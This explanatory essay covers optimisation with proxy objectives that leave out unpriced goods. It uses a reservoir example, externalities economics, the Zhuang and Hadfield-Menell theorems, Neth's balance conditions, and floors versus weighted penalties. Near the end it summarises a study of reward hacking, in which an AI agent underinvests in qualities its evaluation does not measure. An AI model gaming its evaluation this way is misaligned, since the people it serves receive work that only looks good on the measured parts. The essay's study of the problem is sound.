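# Optimisation Objectives That Omit Unpriced Goods

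## Objectives, constraints and goods without a price

Optimisation means finding the available choice that scores highest on a chosen measure. Engineers use it to run dams and power grids, firms to plan production, and governments to decide where farms, forests and houses should go. The method takes the measure as given. If the measure leaves out something people value, that thing gets no weight in the calculation, and the choice with the best score can be a poor one for the people who have to live with it. Economists have studied a closely related problem, costs and benefits that markets fail to price, for about a century. Philosophers and computer scientists came to it later, with automated systems in mind.

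### The basic terms

The water in a reservoir might go through turbines to make electricity, onto fields as irrigation, or down to a wetland. The *optimiser* is whoever or whatever divides the water, such as a manager, a ministry or a computer program. The *objective* is the quantity the optimiser is meant to maximise, such as income from electricity sales.

A *constraint* is a condition that every allowed solution must meet, even if meeting it gives a worse result on the objective. Some constraints are physical. For example, nobody can release more water than the reservoir holds. Others are set by law or by a deliberate decision, such as a rule that the wetland must receive at least four units a year. A constraint like this one, which guarantees at least a set amount of a good, is a *floor*. An optimiser will give up some of one good in its objective to get more of another, but it cannot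 go below a floor.

*True utility* is the full value of an outcome to the people concerned, counting electricity, crops, the wetland and anything else they care about. Nobody can write this quantity down for a real river, so the optimiser uses a simplified stand-in, called a *proxy objective*. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Neth grants that proxies are useful, since people can act on them when the thing itself is too complicated to measure. True utility is also an idealisation, because nobody can combine an outcome's value to many people into one number without first deciding how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Neth sets that difficulty aside, because proxies can cause trouble even where a correct set of trade-offs exists.

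*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns these ideas into a small mathematical model, and Neth's analysis starts from it. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each thing people value. True utility rises whenever any of these numbers rises. A constraint function C also rises with each of them, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so at some point more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a lower bound. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L goods, where J < L. The rest are *omitted goods*, which matter to people but do not appear in the objective.

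Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that designers leave things out of an objective because engineering and cognitive limits make it impractical to list everything people care about. In their example of a website that recommends content, advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of people's engagement is costly to measure, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and engagement in the objective and leave out well-being.

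A proxy can also be flawed without omitting anything. Neth mentions proxies that count every good but weight them badly, and proxies that track something merely correlated with what people want. Omission is the more drastic fault because an omitted good adds nothing to the optimiser's score, while an underweighted one still adds something.

### Why some goods have no price

A company can most easily include a good in its objective when the good has a price, because the price is a ready-made number. An *unpriced good* is something people value that has no market price, or whose price does not reflect its value.

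Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, gives the classic account of how this happens. Person A provides a paid service to B and, in doing so, also helps or harms other people. A cannot charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them. Smoke from factory chimneys damages buildings and vegetables across a town, and the townspeople pay for extra washing, cleaning and artificial light. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the land next door. Side effects can also be good. A forest may improve the climate beyond the estate, and a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll. Economists now call such an effect an *externality*, a cost or benefit that nobody pays for and that falls on someone who has no part in the decision.

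Pigou describes something close to a proxy objective. Industrialists look to the private return on an investment, which is the part the investor receives, while the social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses. Self-interest does damage only when the two returns differ, by putting too many resources into smoky factories and too few into lighthouses. A better contract cannot fix this, because the people affected are not parties to it. Pigou therefore looked to the state, which can tax activities with harmful side effects and pay bounties for those with helpful ones.

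Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this framing hides half of the choice, because stopping A from harming B also harms A. If a factory's waste kills the fish in a stream, the question for Coase is whether the fish are worth more than the product that the pollution makes possible. If the parties can bargain at no cost, they will arrive at the more valuable use themselves, whichever of them the law favours.

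The argument uses the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the third steer costs $3 in damages, and the cattle-raiser will keep it only if the extra meat is worth more than that plus the other costs of keeping it. If there is no liability, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to have the herd cut from three animals to two, and a cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer gives up that payment. The steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 under either law, so the herd ends up the same size, and the law affects only who pays whom.

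Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and all this can cost more than the bargain would gain. In that case the initial legal position does affect what happens, and a wasteful arrangement may stay in place. The problem is worse when many people are involved, as in Coase's own example of smoke over a town. Coase thought regulation was most likely to help in such cases, but did not conclude that governments should always step in, since regulation has costs of its own and regulators make mistakes. A wetland is more like the smoke example than the cattle example, because those who benefit from it may include fishers, birdwatchers and households some way downstream, most of whom have never met.

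Even if they did meet, each would have a reason not to pay. Economists define a *public good* as one that is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut out people who don't pay. Clean air is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry describes a radio station that costs 150 and that Bob and Sally each value at 100. The station is worth having, because they value it at 200 in total, and each would gain 25 if they split the cost. But if Sally contributes, Bob gains 100 by not paying and only 25 by paying his half. If she doesn't, he gets nothing by not paying and loses 50 by paying the full cost himself. He is better off not paying in both cases, and so is Sally, so the station never opens. People who wanted to buy water for a wetland together would face the same temptation to let the others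 pay.

Irrigation water has a price but is still unpriced in the sense that matters here. The price of water covers, at best, the physical cost of supplying it, and almost never the damage to the river or the water's value in other uses. Irrigation accounts for about 70% of water use worldwide, according to *Water Pricing, Costs and Markets* (Wheeler, Nauges and Grafton, 2023), yet farmers mostly pay much less for water than households do, and very little in most European countries. Within the EU, irrigation also recovers a significantly smaller share of its costs than household water supply and sanitation do, according to the OECD's *Financing Water Security*.

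Part of the explanation is political pressure to keep water cheap, and part is measurement. Wheeler and colleagues note that most environmental goods never trade in a market, so there is no price to copy, and that in a 2019 survey of 38 countries, fewer than half even partially metered, monitored or reported the water that agriculture took. Australia, Chile, Mexico, Spain and the United States do use market mechanisms for some of their agricultural water.

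Crops sell at market prices, but the water that grows them does not. Whether an objective omits irrigation depends on whose objective it is. A power company that earns its money from electricity, and little or nothing from water released to farmers, can leave irrigation out. A farm ministry that wants a large harvest will include irrigation and may well leave out electricity. Neither has an obvious reason to count the wetland. An objective can therefore include an unpriced good if a ministry decides to count it, and a company's objective can omit a priced good that the company does not sell.

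### A reservoir with three uses

The reservoir can now have some numbers. It holds 49 units of water, of which h go to power, i to irrigation and w to the wetland. Each unit goes to one use only. (That is a simplification, since on many rivers the water that has passed through a turbine can still reach a field or a marsh further down.) The physical constraints are that h + i + w cannot exceed 49 and that no use can receive less than zero. True utility is

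6√h + 3√i + 2√w.

The weights 6, 3 and 2 reflect how much people care about each use. The square roots give each use diminishing returns, so the wetland's first unit of water adds 2 to true utility and its second adds about 0.8.

| Division of the water | h, i, w | Arithmetic | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 36, 9, 4 | 6×6 + 3×3 + 2×2 | 49 |
| Equal split | 16⅓ each | (6 + 3 + 2) × 4.041 | about 44.5 |
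| Power alone | 49, 0, 0 | 6×7 + 0 + 0 | 42 |
| Mostly irrigation | 9, 36, 4 | 6×3 + 3×6 + 2×2 | 40 |

The best division is 36, 9 and 4 because a little extra water would then add the same amount in each use. That rate, the derivative of each term, is 3/√h for power, 1.5/√i for irrigation and 1/√w for the wetland. All three rates equal 0.5 at this division, so moving water between uses gains nothing. The shadow price of the 49-unit limit, roughly what one more unit of water would add, is also 0.5. The wetland's share is small even in the best division. Coase's point about reciprocal harm applies here, because giving the marsh more than four units would lose more in power and crops than the marsh gained.

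An optimiser whose proxy objective is power alone, 6√h, sends all 49 units to the turbines because each one raises its score. The last unit adds only about 0.4 to true utility. It would have added 3 on the fields or 2 in the wetland, but the objective includes neither benefit. The resulting true utility is 42, seven less than the best allocation gives.

Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they began, so a dry wetland does not by itself prove that the optimiser did harm on balance. If the water was split equally, optimising for power takes them from about 44.5 down to 42. If most of it was going to irrigation, as in the last row of the table, the same optimiser takes them from 40 up to 42, even though the wetland ends up dry. Neth has a similar example with two goods, x and y, that count equally towards true utility, under the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither good below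 zero. An optimiser that counts only x ends with about 4.25 of x and none of y. People who started with 3 of each lose, while those who started with 2 of each gain slightly.

The equal split is also what an optimiser would choose if its objective weighted all three goods equally. Using those incorrect weights reduces true utility by 4.5 units, compared with 7 units when the objective omits two of the goods.

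### Russell's observation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell likened this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

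In the reservoir example, n is 3, k is 1, and the extreme value is zero. Russell's claim is limited to "unconstrained" variables, and a minimum of four units for the wetland would have stopped the decline at four. The word "often" is also needed, because an omitted good that does not compete for the scarce resource may lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of the claim for their model, in which omitted goods end at their lower bounds. Neth quotes Russell's remark as the intuition behind the argument.

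No single kind of evidence settles how far actual rivers, firms and programs behave like this reservoir. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold. A computer model of a river can show what an optimiser would choose there, provided the modeller has the hydrology right. Surveys record what people say they would pay for an unpriced good, which may differ from what they would really pay. Controlled experiments give the best evidence of cause, but usually in small, artificial settings. Statistical studies cover real officials and platforms, though it is hard to separate the effect of an objective from the effects of other changes at the same time. A case report can prove that something happened once, but gives little idea of how often it happens.

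## Theory: what happens to a good the objective omits

Russell says that optimisers will "often" push omitted variables to extremes, but he does not specify when. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives an exact result for an idealised world, in which an optimiser reduces every omitted good to its lower bound. Whether this leaves people worse off is a separate question, and Neth thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave the wrong conditions under which it does.

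### How the optimiser moves

The world begins in some starting state, such as the equal split of the reservoir. The optimiser changes it bit by bit, and every state along the way has to satisfy the constraints. Beyond this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the proxy objective's score eventually approaches the highest value the constraints allow, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

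The theory assumes that the proxy objective is *strictly increasing*, so more of a counted good always raises the score. The constraint function C, which may not exceed zero, is also strictly increasing, so more of any good uses up some of what is available. Both functions are continuous, so a tiny change in the goods never makes their values jump. For the reservoir, C is h + i + w − 49, and h, i and w each have a lower bound of zero.

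### Why omitted goods end at their lower bounds

Theorem 1 is the formal version of Russell's remark. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its lower bound in that state. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that the optimiser has settled on a final state in which some omitted good k is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce k slightly, but not so far that it reaches the bound. The score stays the same, because the proxy objective does not depend on k.
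3. C falls, because it rises and falls with every good. It was zero or less before, so it is now below zero, which leaves some slack.
4. Use the slack to add a little of a counted good j. Because C is continuous, a small enough addition keeps it at or below zero.
5. The new state is possible and has a higher score, because the score always rises with j. The original state did not have the highest possible score after all, so the optimiser would not have settled there.

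Suppose an optimiser that counts only power has left four units of the reservoir's water in the wetland. Moving one unit to the turbines raises the score, since it adds power and nothing is subtracted for the wetland's loss. The same is true of each remaining unit, so the optimiser moves them all.

Neth points out that the proof does not use true utility, so it also covers a proxy that measures something people do not value in itself. Suppose people care only about x, and the designer has the optimiser maximise y because the two have usually been correlated. If both draw on the same resource, the optimiser will take it from x to produce more y, until x reaches its lower bound. Neth sees this as one explanation of why a reliable correlation can disappear once somebody optimises for the proxy.

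The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the model, complained that a cursory reader could miss how much depends on the "strictly increasing" assumptions. The reviewer's rough restatement of Theorem 1 was that if going in one direction always makes more utility available in other directions, an optimiser will go as far as it can in that direction. This restatement is fair, so any argument about real cases has to be mostly about whether the assumptions hold. Another reviewer objected that the model presupposes an AI able to perform any task, which no system could do at the time, but the proof needs far less. A program that schedules dam releases has enough power if it can move water from the marsh to the turbines.

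Theorem 1 also does not show that driving every omitted good to its minimum is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the resulting state "may not even be suboptimal".

### A recommender system with four goods

Their website example shows how the same optimiser can help at first and then do harm. The site produces advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. Because of the squaring, each extra unit of a good uses up more of the limit than the last, so the best outcome is an even mix, with 5 of each good and a true utility of 20.

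The designers count only revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the site starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. If the optimiser then raises revenue and engagement together and wastes nothing, the site goes through the following states.

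| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the trade raises true utility, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the halfway row, each gain on the proxy is outweighed by the loss in diversity and well-being. True utility falls by nearly 1.9 points over the last 0.14 points of proxy gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar curve, in which true utility rises, levels off and then drops. In their example, it ends below its starting value whichever two of the four goods the designers count.

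As with the reservoir, whether the site ends up better off depends on where it starts. A site that began with only 3 of each good would rise in value from 12 to 14.14.

The example also differs from the general model in that its constraint rises with a good only while that good is above zero, because the square of a negative number is positive. This limits the damage, since pushing diversity below zero would free no resources and the optimiser would stop at zero even if the lower bound were much lower.

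### How bad the outcome can get

Theorem 2 covers cases where the damage has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if it is certain to eventually bring true utility down to a given level u or lower. The theorem considers the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds on goods. If this set is *compact* for every u, then optimising any proxy that omits a good is u-costly for every u, provided that the lower bound of an omitted good is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

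A set in ordinary space is compact if it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded (it fits inside some finite box). The sets in Theorem 2 are closed because U and C are continuous, so they only need to be bounded. In practice, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

Neth's example with two goods, in which true utility is x + y and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, meets this requirement. Neither good can rise above about 4.32, so if one of them falls without limit, the total does too. Another of Neth's examples, in which true utility is x + 2y and x + y cannot exceed 5, does not meet it. However little x is left, giving up a unit of it makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. An optimiser that counts only y will therefore reduce x to its lower bound, which also maximises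 true utility.

The proof of Theorem 2 reuses the swap from Theorem 1. Because the set of possible states with true utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Starting from that state, the optimiser can give up a little of the omitted good, if its lower bound leaves room, and add a little of a counted good. This produces a possible state with a higher score than anything in the set. Any possible state that scores above the set's maximum lies outside the set, so its true utility is below u. An optimiser that keeps pursuing the highest score will eventually reach such a state.

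Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation in which compactness holds. They define the *sensitivity* of a good as the true utility that a little more of it would add, divided by the amount by which it would raise C. This is roughly what people get from the good per unit of resource. Compactness holds if three conditions are met. First, each good's sensitivity never rises as the amount grows, and approaches zero. Second, U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each good. Third, each unit of any good uses at least some fixed minimum of the resource. The first condition means that each extra unit of a good adds less utility, uses more of the resource, or both, and neither is unusual. In the reservoir, the sensitivities are 3/√h, 1.5/√i and 1/√w, which all shrink towards zero as the amount of water grows.

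### Neth's two objections

Theorem 2 still cannot establish that the reservoir's users will lose, because water cannot go below zero. Neth's first objection is that, under compactness, harm is certain only if the lower bounds are low enough, and in a given case they may not be. In the example with x and y, people who start with 2 of each gain slightly from an optimiser that counts only x, but only because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −1, the same optimiser would end with about 4.29 of x, and true utility would drop from 4 to about 3.29. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not by itself determine whether people gain or lose.

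The second objection is that compactness excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. If true utility can never be less than m, the set in Theorem 2 contains every state that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0. That set is unbounded, because C allows any good to fall without limit, so it is not compact.

Neth finds this exclusion implausible, because an optimiser can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), an S-shaped function that always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks every state exactly as x + y does, so the best state is still about 3.32 of each good. An optimiser that counts only x still goes to the corner, and people who start with 3 of each still lose, but compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is another reason not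 to require them.

Theorem 2 has to exclude cases where true utility has a worst possible value, because losses in those cases cannot be unlimited. The theorem is correct about unlimited losses, but Neth wants a condition for ordinary losses, which may still be very large.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions for this purpose. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every state with the highest possible true utility contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted good. Optimising the proxy then cannot achieve the highest possible true utility, because by Theorem 1 it leaves every omitted good at its minimum.

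The reservoir satisfies Minimal Balance for any proxy that leaves something out, since the best division, 36, 9 and 4, gives each use some water. Because of the square roots, the first drop of water in each use adds an enormous amount of true utility per unit, so it is never best to give a use nothing. If each unit in the wetland instead always added 0.4 to true utility, the best division would be 39.2 units for power, 9.8 for irrigation and none for the wetland, because the last unit in each of the other two uses would add about 0.48. An objective that counted only power and irrigation, with the right weights, would then produce the best division, even though it omitted something people value.

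Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades as the measure rises but the goal still reaches its maximum, and a strong case, in which the goal falls to its minimum. Minimal Balance rules out the perfect outcome of the benign case but does not imply the strong case.

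Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining, in which each good is a party negotiating over a fixed stock of resources and the omitted goods are the parties without representation. A sensible agreement would not leave all of the unrepresented parties with nothing. The analogy is more convincing when the goods are the well-being of different people than when they are uses of water, since it is quite possible that one use of water is not worth the resources it would take.

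Falling short of the best possible outcome is a weak criticism, because almost everything people do falls short of it. *Actual Balance* therefore compares the outcome with the status quo. It holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and today's state is better than every possible state in which that good is at its minimum. Optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they were, because it ends in one of those states.

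Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might gain from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the present situation is better than any number of papers with no significance, then Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually do harm. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance. The best possible state is at least as good as today's, and today's is better than any state without the omitted good, so the best state must include some of it.

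Both conditions need less precise information about value than compactness does. Checking Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, so replacing x + y with the S-shaped function does not affect it. Someone applying it would still face the difficult judgement of whether the current valley is better than any possible valley with a dry marsh, but would not have to put a figure on the wetland.

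In the reservoir example, the equal split has a true utility of 44.46. If the fields receive nothing, the best remaining division gives 44.1 units to power and 4.9 to the wetland, for a true utility of 44.27. This is slightly lower, so Actual Balance narrowly holds for irrigation. Any objective that omits irrigation will therefore leave people worse off than the equal split did, even if it includes the wetland and weights it correctly.

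Actual Balance fails for the wetland. If the wetland receives nothing, the best division is 39.2 for power and 9.8 for irrigation, worth 46.96. An optimiser that counts only power and irrigation, with the right weights, will choose this division. The wetland dries up, and true utility rises by 2.5. An optimiser can therefore eliminate an omitted good while making people better off in total.

The total does not show who gained. The fishers downstream may have lost their living while households upstream have cheaper electricity and more food.

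Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, so an objective can still cause harm when the condition does not hold. If the optimiser counted power and irrigation but swapped their weights, it would end at about 37.6, well below the equal split. Listing every good does not remove this danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that an objective with the wrong trade-offs can lead to the worst point on the *Pareto front*, the set of states in which no good can increase unless another decreases.

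### Measuring the loss

Minimal Balance guarantees a positive *ideal proxy loss*, which is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility that the proxy optimiser reaches. Actual Balance guarantees a positive *actual proxy loss*, which is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility that the proxy optimiser reaches. Actual loss can never exceed ideal loss, since the starting state cannot be better than the best possible state.

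The table gives both for three possible objectives. Each has the correct weights on the goods it includes and starts from the equal split.

| Goods in the objective | Final division (h, i, w) | True utility | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 49, 0, 0 | 42 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Power and wetland | 44.1, 0, 4.9 | 44.27 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Power and irrigation | 39.2, 9.8, 0 | 46.96 | 2.0 | −2.5 |

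If the starting point is the mostly irrigated division, worth 40, even the objective that includes only power has an actual loss of −2, which is a gain of 2.

Neth uses ideal loss to decide when a proxy is good enough. Finding and maximising true utility has costs, such as surveys and monitoring, and is worthwhile if they are no more than the ideal loss. For an optimiser that counts only power, the better objective is worth up to 7 units of true utility. For one that already counts power and irrigation, it is worth about 2, so an expensive study of the marsh might not be justified. In practice, nobody can calculate the ideal loss exactly without knowing the true utility function, which the study was meant to discover.

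### When the assumptions fail

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on trading some of an omitted good for more of a counted one. If that trade is impossible or does not raise the objective, the theorem gives no reason to expect the omitted good to decline.

The clearest case is water that serves two uses in turn. Suppose that all of the reservoir's water goes through the turbines and then reaches the fields and the marsh downstream. An optimiser that counts only power still sends all 49 units through the turbines, but all 49 are then available below the dam, and shutting off the marsh would not generate any more electricity. The best division would be about 34 units for the fields and 15 for the marsh, which would raise true utility to about 67. The power objective gives no reason either to choose that division or to prevent it.

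On real rivers, whether hydropower competes with irrigation depends a lot on timing. If people use the most electricity in winter and crops need water in summer, the operator will release the water when farmers cannot use it. According to IFPRI, the International Food Policy Research Institute, *Hydropower versus irrigation* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2017) found that 54% of the world's installed hydropower capacity, or 507 gigawatts, competes directly with irrigation. This happens in regions including India, Central Asia, Oceania, northern Europe and the central United States. Another 8%, about 79 gigawatts, strengthens irrigation, for example in China's Yellow and Yangtze basins and most river basins of Southeast Asia. The study found no significant relationship for the rest. So for irrigation, the swap on which Theorem 1 depends seems to be available for about half of the world's hydropower.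 The figures do not cover wetlands, which may need floods at times that suit neither farmers nor power companies.

A counted good may also depend on an omitted one. A fishing company that leaves a marsh out of its accounts still has a reason to keep it wet if its fish spawn there. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, discuss a similar effect in AI systems. In their model, an AI agent divides a limited amount of effort among many qualities of its work, and the evaluation that shapes its behaviour covers only some of them. Effort spent on reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so work on an evaluated quality can also improve an unevaluated one. They conclude that this reduces the neglect of unevaluated qualities but does not end it, as long as some of those qualities are imperfectly correlated with all the evaluated ones.

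Their model also differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's in that the agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designer really wants, which makes the main result milder. If λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives, and w is the true weight of a quality, then an unevaluated quality has a weight of (1 − λ)w, where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser would give it zero. Such a quality receives less effort than it should, but not necessarily none. If the marginal return on effort grows without limit as effort approaches zero, as it does with a square root, every quality receives some effort. Otherwise the agent may put no effort into some of them.

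The theorem can also fail because the objective stops rising, which removes the incentive to take resources from omitted goods but creates none to supply them. Suppose the power company has sold a fixed amount of electricity, which takes 36 units of water to generate, and earns nothing for producing more. Once it has released those 36 units, it has no reason to take the other 13. They could go to the fields and the wetland in the ideal proportions, 9 and 4, which would raise true utility to 49, but the company would earn just as much if they stayed behind the dam and true utility remained at 36.

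An omitted good is safe when the resource it shares with the counted goods is not scarce. In a very wet year, the reservoir may hold far more water than the turbines can pass, so draining the marsh would not help them generate more power. An omitted good is also safe if it uses a resource that the counted goods do not need.

Finally, the optimiser may not control the omitted good. According to IFPRI, irrigation in Pakistan has priority over power generation in access to water, even though the country is very short of electricity. A power company there could leave farming out of its objective and still be unable to take the farmers' water. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent this kind of failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on that, since events outside the optimiser's control can just as easily make matters worse.

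### Speed

The two theorems guarantee only where the optimiser ends up. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead" and notes that nothing follows about how quickly it gets there without further assumptions about the route.

In the recommender example, true utility peaks when the proxy score is about 71% of its maximum. It falls back to its starting level at 99%, so all of the net loss comes in the last 1%. An optimiser that stopped before then might leave true utility higher than it started. But that pattern depends on the route in the table, where the optimiser raises both counted goods evenly and wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model also permits an optimiser that destroys a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a counted one, in which case true utility drops immediately. Actual Balance is compatible with either pattern.

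How quickly the omitted good is lost probably varies widely between real cases. A program that plans a dam's releases can find that 49, 0, 0 scores highest before any water is released, and the marsh could be dry within a season. In a department that rewards staff for publishing more papers, the papers may take years to become worthless. In that time someone may notice and change the objective, which is one of the remedies discussed in both papers.

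## Theory: adding a minimum or adding a value

A planner who notices that the objective omits the wetland has two obvious ways to repair it. One is to add a minimum, so that the optimiser still maximises electricity but must leave the wetland at least four units of water. The other is to include the wetland's water in the objective, with a value relative to electricity. If the planner knows everything and the problem has a suitable mathematical form, both repairs lead to the same division of the water. They go wrong in different ways, so the choice depends largely on what the planner does not know and how much harm a mistake would do.

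### What a floor costs

Suppose the optimiser maximises the value of power, 6√h, while a regulator requires at least 9 units for irrigation and 4 for the wetland. The optimiser supplies exactly those amounts and sends the other 36 units through the turbines. This is the best division, even though its objective gives crops and birds no value.

To find out what the floors cost, economists write down a *Lagrangian*. This is a single expression that adds to the objective the slack in each constraint, multiplied by a number called a multiplier:

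L = 6√h + λ(49 − h − i − w) + μ(i − 9) + ν(w − 4).

The first bracket is the water left unused, and the other two are the amounts by which irrigation and the wetland exceed their floors. At the solution, no small change in h, i or w can raise L, so its slope in each direction is zero:

- for power, 3/√h − λ = 0
- for irrigation, μ − λ = 0
- for the wetland, ν − λ = 0.

All three multipliers therefore equal 3/√h, which is 0.5 when h is 36. The multiplier on a floor is its shadow price, the rate at which the objective would rise if the regulator lowered the floor. Lowering the wetland floor from 4 to 3 gives the turbines 37 units and raises the value of power from 36 to about 36.5, a gain close to the multiplier of 0.5.

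A floor that does not change the solution has a shadow price of zero. If the objective already included the wetland at its proper value, the optimiser would allocate 4 units to it without a floor, so relaxing a floor of 3 would gain nothing.

The shadow price measures how much the objective falls when the floor rises by one unit, which may be very different from what the good is worth. Suppose the regulator had set the wetland's floor at 20 units. The turbines would also get 20 units, and the shadow price would be about 0.67, but the last unit of water in the marsh would add only 0.22 to true utility, so the floor would be too high. With a floor of 4 units, the shadow price and the benefit of the last unit are both 0.5. A planner can get the shadow price from the optimiser's calculations, but has to estimate the benefit from another source, such as a survey of what people would pay.

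### When a price does the same job

The planner could replace the floors with the shadow price by adding 0.5 to the objective for each unit of water left for the fields or the marsh. The optimiser then maximises 6√h + 0.5i + 0.5w. It takes water from the turbines until the last unit there is also worth 0.5, which again leaves 36 units for power.

This solution is incomplete, because the other 13 units earn 0.5 each whether they go to the fields or the wetland. Sending all 13 to the fields therefore scores the same as splitting them 9 and 4. A constant price determines how much water is diverted from the turbines, but not how it is divided. To determine the division, the planner has to include the diminishing returns of irrigation and the wetland, 3√i and 2√w, in the objective, which requires more knowledge than setting a single price.

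Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state the general result in *Position*, a paper on machine learning, where engineers often replace a requirement with a penalty in the objective. If a problem is *convex* and has multipliers, using those multipliers as fixed weights makes the constrained solution one of the optima of the weighted objective. It may not be the only one, as the reservoir shows. Roughly, a problem is convex if any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed and scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores.

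The proof in *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* depends on the shape of a curve, which in the reservoir example is the value of power, 6√(49 − r), when r units of water are reserved for the fields and the marsh. Each further unit reserved reduces that value by more than the one before. If the objective adds 0.5 for each reserved unit, the optimiser will therefore reserve water until the reduction reaches 0.5, at r = 13. If each further unit reduced the value of power by less than the one before, there would be no such stopping point.

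### Solutions that no weight can find

A marsh may have increasing returns, because the first water might soak away before anything can breed in it, while later water floods ground that is already wet. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 49 units of water go only to power and the marsh, with h units going to power and w to the marsh. Electricity equals h, and habitat equals w²/49, so 7 units of water produce 1 unit of habitat and 49 units produce 49.

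Every division that uses all the water is on the Pareto front, since more habitat always means less electricity. But an optimiser that maximises electricity plus v times habitat, for some fixed weight v, will only choose one of the two ends of the front. It sends all the water to the turbines if v is below 1 and to the marsh if v is above 1. At v = 1 both ends score 49, while an equal split of the water scores 36.75.

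This would not matter if people wanted one of the extremes. Suppose instead that true utility is √electricity + √habitat, with diminishing returns in both. Each extreme is then worth 7, and the best division gives 36.75 units to the marsh and is worth 8.75. An optimiser that maximises electricity subject to a floor of 36.75 for the marsh will find this division, but no weight on habitat will lead an optimiser to it. Even if v is set to the shadow price of habitat at that point, which is two-thirds of a unit of electricity, the objective gives this division the lowest score of any that uses all the water.

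In optimisation theory, such a floor belongs to the *epsilon-constraint method*. The analyst keeps one good as the objective, sets bounds on all the others, and solves the problem repeatedly with different bounds to trace the Pareto front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) compares this with the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each good by a weight and adds the results. If every weight is positive, the weighted sum always finds a point on the front. It is guaranteed to reach every point only under convexity, and where the front bends inwards, no set of weights can reach some points. The epsilon-constraint method can reach every point, because the analyst can set each bound to the good's value at that point.

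*A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect with two problems that have the same allowed solutions and the same Pareto-optimal solutions. In the convex problem, positive weights lead to the analytical solution in the interior. In the non-convex problem, that solution is still Pareto-optimal, but it is the worst point for the weighted objective, as in the marsh example.

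Such shapes occur in engineering. De Weer and colleagues study topology optimisation, in which a program designs a structure by adding and removing material to balance weight against stiffness and strength. They found that the Pareto front consisted of segments from several local fronts, which left it with gaps and inward bends, whereas much of the earlier literature reported smooth convex curves. A river with pumps that are either on or off, or with a fishery that collapses below a certain flow, is unlikely to have a convex front either, though they did not study rivers.

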